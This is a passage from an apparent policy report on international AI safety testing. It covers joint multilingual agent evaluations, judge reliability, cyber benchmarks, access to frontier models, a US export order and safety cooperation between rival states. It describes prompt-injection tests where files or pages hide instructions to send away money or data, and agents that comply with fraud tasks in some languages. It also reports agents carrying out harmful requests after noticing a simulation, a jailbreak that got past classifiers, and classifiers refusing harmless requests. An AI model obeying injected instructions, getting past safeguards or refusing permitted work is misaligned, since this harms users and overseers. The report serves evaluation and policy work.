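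In Singapore's part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent used a larger closed model and the other a smaller open-weight model. Some requests were openly malicious, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send away money or private data, and the agent had to do the task without obeying that instruction. The remaining requests were harmless but easy to handle badly, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

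Averaged across the languages, the larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the time and the smaller about 23 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret as measures of safety, because an agent failed whether it leaked a password, refused a harmless request or couldn't get its tools to work. France's team thought a single pass rate for such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

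An agent can also appear safe because it is less capable. Both agents, particularly the smaller one, did better in Farsi than in English when the user's request was harmless, even if it led to a hidden malicious instruction. The Canadian team that handled Farsi suspected that the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in that language, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A country that saw only the Farsi pass rates could conclude the opposite.

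Translation affected the scores in less obvious ways. In Telugu, agents sometimes changed a person's name back into the Latin alphabet, and the tool couldn't find the name because it needed an exact match. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced the Kenyan mobile-money service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which is familiar in India. This made the tasks more realistic for Hindi speakers, but the Hindi and English agents were no longer tested on quite the same tasks.

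With 156 tasks and one run of each, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference. South Korea paired each English result with the Korean result for the same task. The verdict differed between the two languages in 59 of 239 pairs, and 50 of those were passes in English and failures in Korean. This paired result is much better evidence of a real difference than two overall pass rates would be.

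### Who checks the judges?

Two further models graded the work, and so did people who knew each language. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports averages of about 23 and 28 per cent. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

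The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. But an evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the judges were sometimes too strict. In Japan's results for the larger agent in English, one judge gave a pass rate of 66 per cent on openly malicious requests, where Japan's annotators gave 49. On harmless requests with hidden instructions, the same judge gave 26 per cent and the annotators gave 66.

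Kenya's contribution shows why local knowledge helps. Its institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, and the tools for them, based on crimes such as phishing and impersonation. One task required the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and get a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu. In another task, both agents helped a fake salesperson take a payment by phone. One judge correctly marked this as a failure in English but passed it in Telugu. An evaluator who relied on that judge would have missed the problem in Telugu, where the safeguards were weaker.

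Human graders from different countries also disagreed about the same agent. On the same 25 harmless tasks in English, Australia reports that the smaller agent passed three (12 per cent), while Japan reports seven (28 per cent). The sample is small, and the two teams may have treated technical failures differently. According to Japan's chapter, its labels for the models may also not match the main report's, but most of its other English figures are close to Australia's.

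How evaluators count unclear cases can make the judges look better or worse. When Seah and colleagues calculate overall disagreement rates, they leave out cases that people found impossible to assess. Australia's chapter on Mandarin reports that disagreement on leaks of information was as high as 65 per cent for one judge, partly because of such cases.

Members did correct some faults during the exercise. An early version of the judges' instructions described only ways to fail, and successful outcomes sometimes matched them, so the team rewrote the instructions to define passes as well. France noticed that the judge was also told to work out whether a request was malicious, which the test's designers already knew. It wrote a simpler version and tried it on another model.

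### What changes an agent's hacking score

In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran hacking tasks on two openly released models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. They started from the same baseline and varied one setting at a time, which made each setting's effect easier to see. Most changes had little effect on scores. This was somewhat unexpected after the first joint test, and suggests that how much prompts affect scores depends heavily on the model and the task.

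The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, E solved about 68 per cent of the tasks in the Intercode benchmark but only about 11 per cent of those in Cybench. Two governments that used different benchmarks could therefore run their tests perfectly and still disagree about whether E was a fairly capable hacker or a poor one.

Temperature also mattered for one model. E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while F's performance hardly changed. The report's closing summary reverses the two models, but its detailed results consistently show the drop in E's scores. F was probably less affected because it ran with two other settings that ruled out improbable tokens, so a higher temperature added less randomness. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature and still run quite different tests if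 their other settings differed.

When the institutes doubled E's limit of 2.5 million tokens on Cybench, it solved almost nothing more, because it had been repeating itself. E had used up the original limit in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts, which wrongly suggested that the limit was too low. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models may make better use of extra tokens, and the Network's guidance cites other British work in which success on cyber tasks rose with the token limit. An old limit could therefore make a newer model look safer than it is.

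Some failures came from the test environment. A keyword search found signs of faults such as missing files or broken connections in 13 per cent of E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of F's. One task told the agents to open a file called encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Keyword searches are crude, and the agents could sometimes work around the faults, so the figures don't show how many tasks the agents would otherwise have solved. Because such faults can affect scores, someone needs to read the logs before comparing two countries' results.

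The United States is not named among the participants in this third exercise, although it had helped to run the first and contributed to the analysis of the second. Its absence from one exercise is poor evidence that it had stopped cooperating. The team used a version of Cybench and agents to attempt it, both published by the American institute. The United States also remained involved in work on methods. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, published by NIST, the American standards agency, announced an agreed list of testing practices on behalf of the Network, and the guidance of July 2026 relies heavily on a NIST draft.

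### Korea and Singapore test the same agents

The most direct comparison between countries comes from a joint test by the South Korean and Singaporean institutes. They tested whether agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary office work, such as welcoming new employees or handling refunds, when nobody was attacking the agents. Both institutes gave three models the same 11 scenarios and ran each scenario ten times, for 660 runs in total, but each institute built its own test environment.

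The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports two measures of safety: the share of runs in which the agent met every applicable safety condition, and the share of all individual conditions that it met.

| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Conditions met, Singapore | Conditions met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
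| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| B (larger, open-weight) | 36% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| C (smaller, open-weight) | 14% | 3% | 64% | 60% |

If a regulator required half of the runs to be fully safe, model A would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. But both institutes ranked the three models in the same order. This suggests that rankings are more consistent between laboratories than pass-or-fail results, at least when the models are far apart.

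The institutes also appear to disagree more on the first measure, where A's scores differ by 22 points, than on the second, where they differ by 5. All-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of this. If a run has four independent conditions, an agent that meets each one 84 per cent of the time will meet all four in about 50 per cent of runs, while an agent that meets each one 79 per cent of the time will do so in about 39 per cent. A gap of 5 points therefore becomes one of 11. The rest must have another cause, such as failures that cluster in particular runs.

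C's scores of 60 per cent in Korea and 64 per cent in Singapore should be compared with care. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes excluded safety conditions that never came into play from the scores. This removed 82 per cent of C's conditions in Korea, leaving 47, and 26 per cent in Singapore, leaving 293. C rarely got far enough in the Korean tests to do any damage, so its score there doesn't show that it was safe.

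The automated judge probably does not explain much of the gap between Korea and Singapore, because people who checked a tenth of the runs disagreed with its safety verdicts 18 per cent of the time in both countries. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in how they had set up the test and its agents. For example, both used a second model to play the user, but Korea's agent had to call this simulated user as a tool to ask it a question, whereas Singapore's software alternated between the two. This may have affected how quickly agents used up their allowed turns. C ran out of turns in 41 of its 110 runs in Korea and in 13 in Singapore.

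The institutes deliberately changed many things at once, so nobody can tell from the totals which difference mattered most. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) explain in the full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, that they kept the environments different to see whether this affected the findings. The report covers 12 tasks and adds two kinds of risk, collecting more data than the task needs and entering systems the task doesn't require. No agent completed every scenario both correctly and safely. The agents leaked data in both environments, so the problem is unlikely to be an accident of one country's software, which is the kind of evidence one would hope to get from independent evaluators.

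Both institutes also tried to make the test look real. In the Network's earlier exercise, some agents had noticed that they were in a simulation, and a few carried out harmful requests while warning against doing so in reality. Korea and Singapore replaced obviously fake names and email addresses and copied the tools that companies use. This improved reliability, but the simulated users sometimes invented details and misled the agents. Two countries that make their tests realistic in different ways may therefore introduce different errors.

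### What the common guidance settles

The Network's guidance of July 2026 deals with several of these problems. It separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for results to be comparable, but prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do. By this standard, the first joint test's GSM8K results needed correcting, while its SQuAD2.0 results needed a clear label showing what each institute had tried to measure.

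The guidance is also meant to keep evaluators from accidentally inflating a model's score. If they refine a prompt on the same questions they use for the reported score, that score will partly reflect how well the prompt fits those questions. The guidance therefore suggests dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators explore with a handful, refine their prompts on about 70 to 80 per cent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. It also recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample, and keeping the full logs of both the model and the judge.

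The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* says the practices it recommends should make results easier to repeat and interpret. The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It explicitly excludes building new tests, attacking a model's safeguards, testing agents, and measuring how much a model helps a person to do harm. The tests that governments care about most largely fall into these excluded areas. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation and still disagree about whether a score is acceptable.

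Secrecy will limit what common guidance can achieve. The three institutes corrected the GSM8K scores because they could read each other's code and logs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but, as AISI summarises it, should withhold details such as data on chemical and biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Withholding them is sensible, since a published test can help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. But outsiders will then find errors hardest to spot in the most dangerous areas, unless governments trust each other enough to exchange the details privately.

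### Language skills without a national model

The joint tests give some support to the case for national capacity. When experts from several countries checked the same results, they found faults in code, prompts and automated grading that one institute might have missed. Speakers of Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu supplied knowledge that more computing power in Britain or America would not have provided.

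But this knowledge didn't depend on having a domestic AI stack. Canada supplied the Farsi and Telugu experts, Australia the Mandarin experts, and Singapore the Hindi experts. Kenya wrote fraud tasks, graded results in Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity logs. Singapore ran the fraud tests for everyone.

Countries also benefit from being able to run tests themselves. If Korea had only graded Singapore's runs, neither institute would have learned how much the test environment mattered. To run its own tests, Korea needed engineers, computing power and access to the models, but it didn't need its own chips or models. The case for national testing capacity is therefore stronger than the case for strong sovereignty.

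None of the exercises compared countries that had sovereign AI stacks with countries that didn't, or tracked a country's cooperation before and after it began building one. France and South Korea, which both support national developers, ran extra tests for the group in 2025. Their testing is somewhat better evidence than their membership that countries can combine national programmes with joint testing. But the participants were a small number of friendly governments that had already chosen to cooperate, and they tested mostly open-weight models, so access was seldom an obstacle.

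## Who is allowed to test the most capable models

Two countries can compare their results on a model only if both have access to it, and many of the most capable models are closed. In 2026 a few American companies decided which outsiders could examine their models, and the American government became increasingly involved in those decisions.

### What an evaluator can find at each level of access

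The lowest level of access is the public interface, the website or programming connection that customers use. It shows how the product responds to ordinary users, including whether it refuses an obviously dangerous request, but it can be a poor guide to what the underlying model can do. In Fable 5, for example, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The user gets a notice when this happens, so a careful tester can exclude those answers, but would then have no measurement of Fable on the questions that matter most. Anthropic also made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

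Early access lets an evaluator test a model before its release, while the developer can still fix faults or delay the launch. The time allowed is often short. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four, after cutting back its planned tests. A voluntary standard for evaluators, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The British defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, cautions against treating early access as better in itself, because a test before release reveals little about what skilled people will do with the model and their own tools afterwards.

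At the next level, the developer switches the safeguards off. Suppose a model with safeguards completes 3 out of 100 hacking tasks. It could be a weak hacker, or a strong one that would complete 60 without them. The strong model needs much better protection, because someone who stole it or found a new jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) could use its full ability. An evaluator who can test both versions learns how dangerous the model is and how much of that danger the safeguards remove. Anthropic's two models of June 2026 made this comparison possible in principle, because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

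Evaluators who have a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it on their own machines for as long as they like. They can study its internal workings, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and keep an unchanged copy so that others can repeat the test. They can also keep their test questions secret from the developer. Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that governments need their own tests because models learn to do well on widely distributed ones.

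Evaluators can also use internal records, such as training logs and reports of earlier faults, to learn whether the developer followed its own safety procedures and what went wrong. These records may become more important as models get better at recognising tests, since a model doing real work inside the company is less likely to treat it as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access much like that of its employees. NPR points out that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies.

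Deeper access often makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer. METR, an evaluation non-profit, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. A government institute has other sources of money, but if developers give it access voluntarily, it has the same reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Who grants access

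Developers usually decide who can test their models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" because no law requires them to give outside evaluators access. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use such evaluators but doesn't require it.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that lets the American government see certain new models before any other partner does. The threshold for which models count is classified, so RUSI objects that outsiders cannot check the criteria. Later that month, OpenAI gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and called it a short-term step. Sobhan's *US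 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), OpenAI complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

#### The United States

The American centre at NIST, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anthropic says that by June 2026 it had worked with American government partners on pre-release testing for nearly two years. It then promised them earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to work alongside government testers.

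The centre also works with companies that build tests. Under a research agreement announced in February 2025, Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested averaged about 50 per cent accuracy, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models often answered questions even after identifying that the information could be misused. Scale keeps the questions private, which protects the test but stops a foreign institute from checking it without the company's help.

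#### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. This drew other governments' attention. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada, among others (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She added that this shouldn't weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

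One institute with good access to models can save several countries from negotiating their own. But if they all rely on Britain's access, they all lose it when Britain does. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the British institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra days earlier, so Britain hadn't lost access to American models in general.

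It is still unclear why Anthropic held the model back. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked it to, but had no confirmation. Later in September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute.

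On 5 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped secure the change. The announcement didn't name every model, so it doesn't show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed that Britain had lost access more widely. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

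Britain's agreements didn't guarantee it access to the most capable models. Its expertise seems to have helped it regain access, since people in Washington were willing to listen.

#### The European Union

Unlike Britain, the European Commission has a legal right to examine models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use its AI Act powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand information and documents, evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order.

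These powers may provide less access than they appear to. Companies are wary of voluntarily showing a model to a regulator that could later use the findings against them. The EU's code of practice for developers also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but doesn't define it, and evaluators disagree about how much is enough.

The Act applies to models that companies offer in Europe, so the Commission also has a weaker claim on a model that a developer offers only to American organisations. If the US government required a licence before a company could show its model to foreigners, the company might have to disobey either the US government or the Commission. The Commission could fine the company or restrict its business in Europe, but neither penalty would give European evaluators access to the model.

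#### Countries with neither agreements nor powers

Most countries have no agreement with a leading developer and no law that applies to one. They can test a product through its public interface after release, download open-weight models, or read what others publish. Developers' own reports often give few details of how they got their results.

Being allowed to use a model doesn't bring a right to test it either. India briefly had better access in June 2026, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for selected cybersecurity defenders, to Indian companies and developers. The American order came only days later, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The Indian participants could have used the model to find flaws in their own systems, but neither they nor their government gained any say in how Anthropic tested it or decided when it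 was safe to release.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, which set no end date, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

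American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. The company switched off both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality at once. Its other models stayed available.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
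| 9 to 12 June | Selected Glasswing partners | The public |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved American organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Access restored, starting with approved American organisations | The public, worldwide |

The licence requirement therefore lasted 18 days for Fable 5, and the public went 19 days without the model. The letter of 26 June waived the requirement only for Mythos 5, and only for the organisations named in an annex and the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. When the government removed the requirement entirely on 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when international Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 again. The government evidently kept some influence over foreign access without a formal order.

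Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

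Anthropic disputed that this was unusually dangerous. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still built a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says the American centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company stood to benefit from these conclusions. One of the models, Kimi K2.7, has open weights, so other laboratories could check part of the comparison if they had the Amazon report.

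Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have had that power. The undersecretary responsible for export controls later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion, a legal technology firm whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued to overturn the order.

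For safety work, the breadth of the order matters more than its length. Anthropic says the British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the licence requirement covered any foreign person, with no exception for allied governments' evaluators in the wording Bloomberg published. It also kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from Mythos 5 until 26 June, and from Fable 5 until 30 June, while the company was improving Fable's safeguards. An evaluation company in California with a Canadian engineer would have faced the same restriction. It is unclear how much testing the order interrupted. The public had no access to Fable while the order was in force, so a delay of two or three weeks may have done little harm. A similar order against a model that Americans could keep using would be worse, because foreign evaluators would lose access while the risks continued.

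#### How other governments read it

Other governments mostly saw the order as a warning about dependence. The European Commission said security was a shared problem and that measures shouldn't discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. At the G7 summit that month, European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance found that the main reaction abroad was concern that the United States held a "kill switch" over AI models. The dangerous abilities that prompted the order received less attention.

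This reaction helps explain why both sides of the debate over sovereign AI cite the case. Defenders of national systems point out that even close allies lost a service in an afternoon and had no say in the decision. Critics can reply that, as they predicted, a government that treated AI as a national asset restricted access under security rules, and foreigners trusted it less afterwards.

The defenders have the stronger argument about everyday services. A country with a good domestic model could have moved important work to it while Fable was off, or to another foreign model, since the order covered only two. Their case is weaker for safety testing, because a French or British model would not have let either government examine Fable. National capacity would help with testing only if it gave the country something the United States wanted in return, or if the country's evaluators were good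 enough that Washington preferred to keep them involved.

### Testing a rival's model without permission

Open-weight models avoid most of these problems, because a foreign institute needs no agreement to test them and nobody can take back the copy it has downloaded. But dangerous users can also download and keep these models without permission, and they can strip out the safeguards.

Governments already use this route to study their rivals' models. In September 2025 the American centre published tests comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre has since tested later Chinese models. In July 2026 Britain's institute studied how open-weight models perform on cyber tasks.

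These tests would be hard to arrange if they depended on diplomacy. But readers have good reason to question whether a government can judge a rival's products neutrally. The American centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which controls exports of American technology and wants foreigners to buy it. Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. These interests could affect which models and dangers the centre chooses to test and which results the government publicises, although they don't by themselves make the DeepSeek figures wrong.

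The comparison can also be uneven without anyone intending it. Fable's protection depends partly on classifiers that run alongside the model, while someone who downloads an open-weight model normally gets it without any filters its developer uses on its own service. Comparing a bare Chinese model with a protected American service would therefore mix differences in how the companies train their models with differences in how they deliver them. That is fair for a hospital choosing between the two as they come, but it is a poor way to decide which country trains its models more carefully. An evaluator should also test the Chinese company's own service.

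American testers can examine the inner workings of a published Chinese model, while Chinese testers can only query most leading American models, if they have access at all. The public evidence may therefore describe the faults of open models in more detail than those of closed ones, and make open models look worse than they are. An independent institute in a third country could correct some of this by repeating the tests. Singapore, for example, has a practical reason to do this because its national programme builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It could repeat a test exactly if the questions were public, but would need the original testers' cooperation if they were secret.

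Open weights also give only a partial view of the frontier. RUSI reports that some open models now come close to the leading systems on cyber tests, although closed models are still better at the most difficult reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. Many countries lack the computing power to run the largest open models. Weights alone also don't show what data a developer used or what its staff saw during training.

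### Trading access for safety commitments

One response to the Fable case is a deal in which the United States guarantees other countries access to frontier models in return for safety and security commitments. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses this idea with considerable doubt in its memo with the Carnegie Endowment. Many countries can meet most of their needs with models that are good enough, but may still want the best ones for a few purposes. The United States could use that demand to obtain, for instance, better protection of the models against theft.

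The workshop behind the memo took place on 17 June, while both Anthropic models were switched off, and participants doubted that other countries would trust an American guarantee. Such doubt can be reason enough to refuse a deal. Suppose a country must make its commitments first, giving up as much as it would gain from three years of access. Access is certain in the first year, continues into each later year with probability p, and never returns once it ends. The expected length of access is then 1/(1 − p) years, so the country breaks even when p is two-thirds. If p is 0.9, it can expect 10 years of access and should accept, but if p is 0.6, it can expect only two and a half years and should refuse.

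A country can raise p if it has something the United States would miss. The memo gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples, but says it isn't clear what countries without such resources could offer. Even strong leverage may work only once, because a supplier that has faced a threat will look for alternatives. Participants also doubted that the American government had the capacity to manage such a complicated set of agreements.

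The governments asked to make safety commitments may also dislike the terms. Many governments worry more about jobs and economic dependence than about catastrophic misuse. They would regard the commitments as a concession to Washington and might do the minimum required. The workshop's participants thought this could change if powerful models became widespread and caused serious harm across borders, such as failures in critical infrastructure.

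A narrower deal would cover only testing. The United States could keep its licensing rule for ordinary foreign users but exempt evaluators at named institutes, who would agree to protect the model and share their results. The Commerce Department already has a way to do this, since the letter of 26 June exempted the organisations in its annex and their foreign employees. The deal would require much less of Washington than guaranteeing access for a whole country, and it would give American testers a second opinion.

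The government could also remove an institute from the annex by sending another letter. A notice period would make the arrangement somewhat safer. If it lasted at least 20 business days, the time AEF-1 suggests an evaluation often needs, an institute that lost its access could usually finish the test it had started.

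## Safety research shared between rival states

In 2026 even Britain couldn't count on early access to American models, and Chinese government laboratories were presumably far less likely to get it. But much safety research doesn't require access to anyone's best model. Two rivals can agree on what counts as an AI incident, or work out how to check how much computing power a data centre uses, without sharing their models.

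Rival states have shared safety work on nuclear weapons, a more dangerous technology than AI. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Both countries wanted to avoid starting a war by accident, and American experts could explain the early devices without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this case and others to examine which AI safety research two hostile states could share.

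### Four risks of sharing

Joint safety research can make AI more powerful everywhere. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method makes models safer but also improves their performance, so a government that wanted the performance gains for itself would hesitate to fund such work jointly.

The research may also help one side more than the other. Techniques that evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability can improve the model's performance in ordinary use too. Telling models to reason step by step, for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A country that is ahead could lose part of its lead by sharing a new technique like this.

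Some projects would reveal secrets that have little to do with AI. To estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know how that infrastructure works and where it is weak, and few governments would share that information with a rival.

The last risk is that a partner acts in bad faith. It might put a backdoor (a hidden means of access) into software that both countries use, or run harmful projects on shared computers.

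When universities work with partners in rival countries, they already check who the partner is, whether it has military links, and whether it is on a sanctions list. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks consider the particular technology. A list of banned organisations can therefore block harmless work, as the mistaken rule at NeurIPS would have done, and miss a risky project with a respectable partner.

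### How the research areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rate research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation against these risks. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures, including developers' safety frameworks and common definitions of an incident. Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use.

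| Research area | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

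Protocols are best suited to cooperation between rival states because the people who write them mostly record what everyone involved already knows. Two governments could agree on a definition of an AI incident without showing each other a model. They could also agree on how developers should protect a model's weights from theft, much as countries share cryptography standards but keep their own systems private.

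Rival states can cooperate on verification with relatively little risk because they can agree in advance what a check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but the aircraft carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. A similar check for AI might confirm or refute a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset. An evaluation that tried to discover what data the developer had used could reveal much more.

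Rivals also have a good reason to develop verification tools together, since neither is likely to trust a device that the other designed alone. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects it, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. Few of the tools are ready, however. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying computing use are at an early stage and that mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour don't yet work for language models.

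Evaluation is riskier for rival states to share than some other safety research, although it is the work that friendly governments have done most together. Tests of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons or hacking involve specialist knowledge that governments guard closely, and a good test also gives a rival a way to measure its progress towards a dangerous ability. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on the theory of what makes any test reliable.

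The infrastructure rating covers very different things. Britain's testing software, Inspect, carries little risk because anyone can use it without seeing a government's own systems. A shared computing cluster for safety research would be much harder to arrange. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the limits extend to overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. Chinese researchers would presumably need an exemption to use a joint cluster containing those chips.

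The ratings reflect the judgement of 22 researchers, none of whom lists a Chinese affiliation. A Chinese panel might worry more about inspectors in Chinese data centres. However, Western and Chinese scientists had already suggested cooperating on verification at an unofficial dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to compare the benefits of each area, so a low rating shows only that sharing is fairly safe. Cooperation on protocols may be safe partly because the two sides exchange so little.

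### What researchers have produced together

The broadest joint work is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on the capabilities and dangers of advanced AI. Britain's science department led it. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim edition of May 2024, along with the European Union and the United Nations. A full edition followed in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues treat the interim report as proof that very different states can work together on the science. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is both the report's first-named author and one of their co-authors, so their view isn't independent. They also warn that governments could put political pressure on surveys like this.

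Researchers from both countries also contributed to the Singapore Consensus on research priorities, which lists areas where even competitors gain from cooperation. The list fits the ratings above on standards and verification, but it also includes evaluations, about which Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious. They differ mainly because the Singapore Consensus considers the benefits to competitors, while Bucknall and colleagues consider the risks. For example, an American test for bioweapons knowledge could be very useful to Chinese evaluators, but Washington might still refuse to share it.

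Both documents help scientists use the same terms and agree on which problems matter, but neither requires a government to share a model, fund a project or stop a release.

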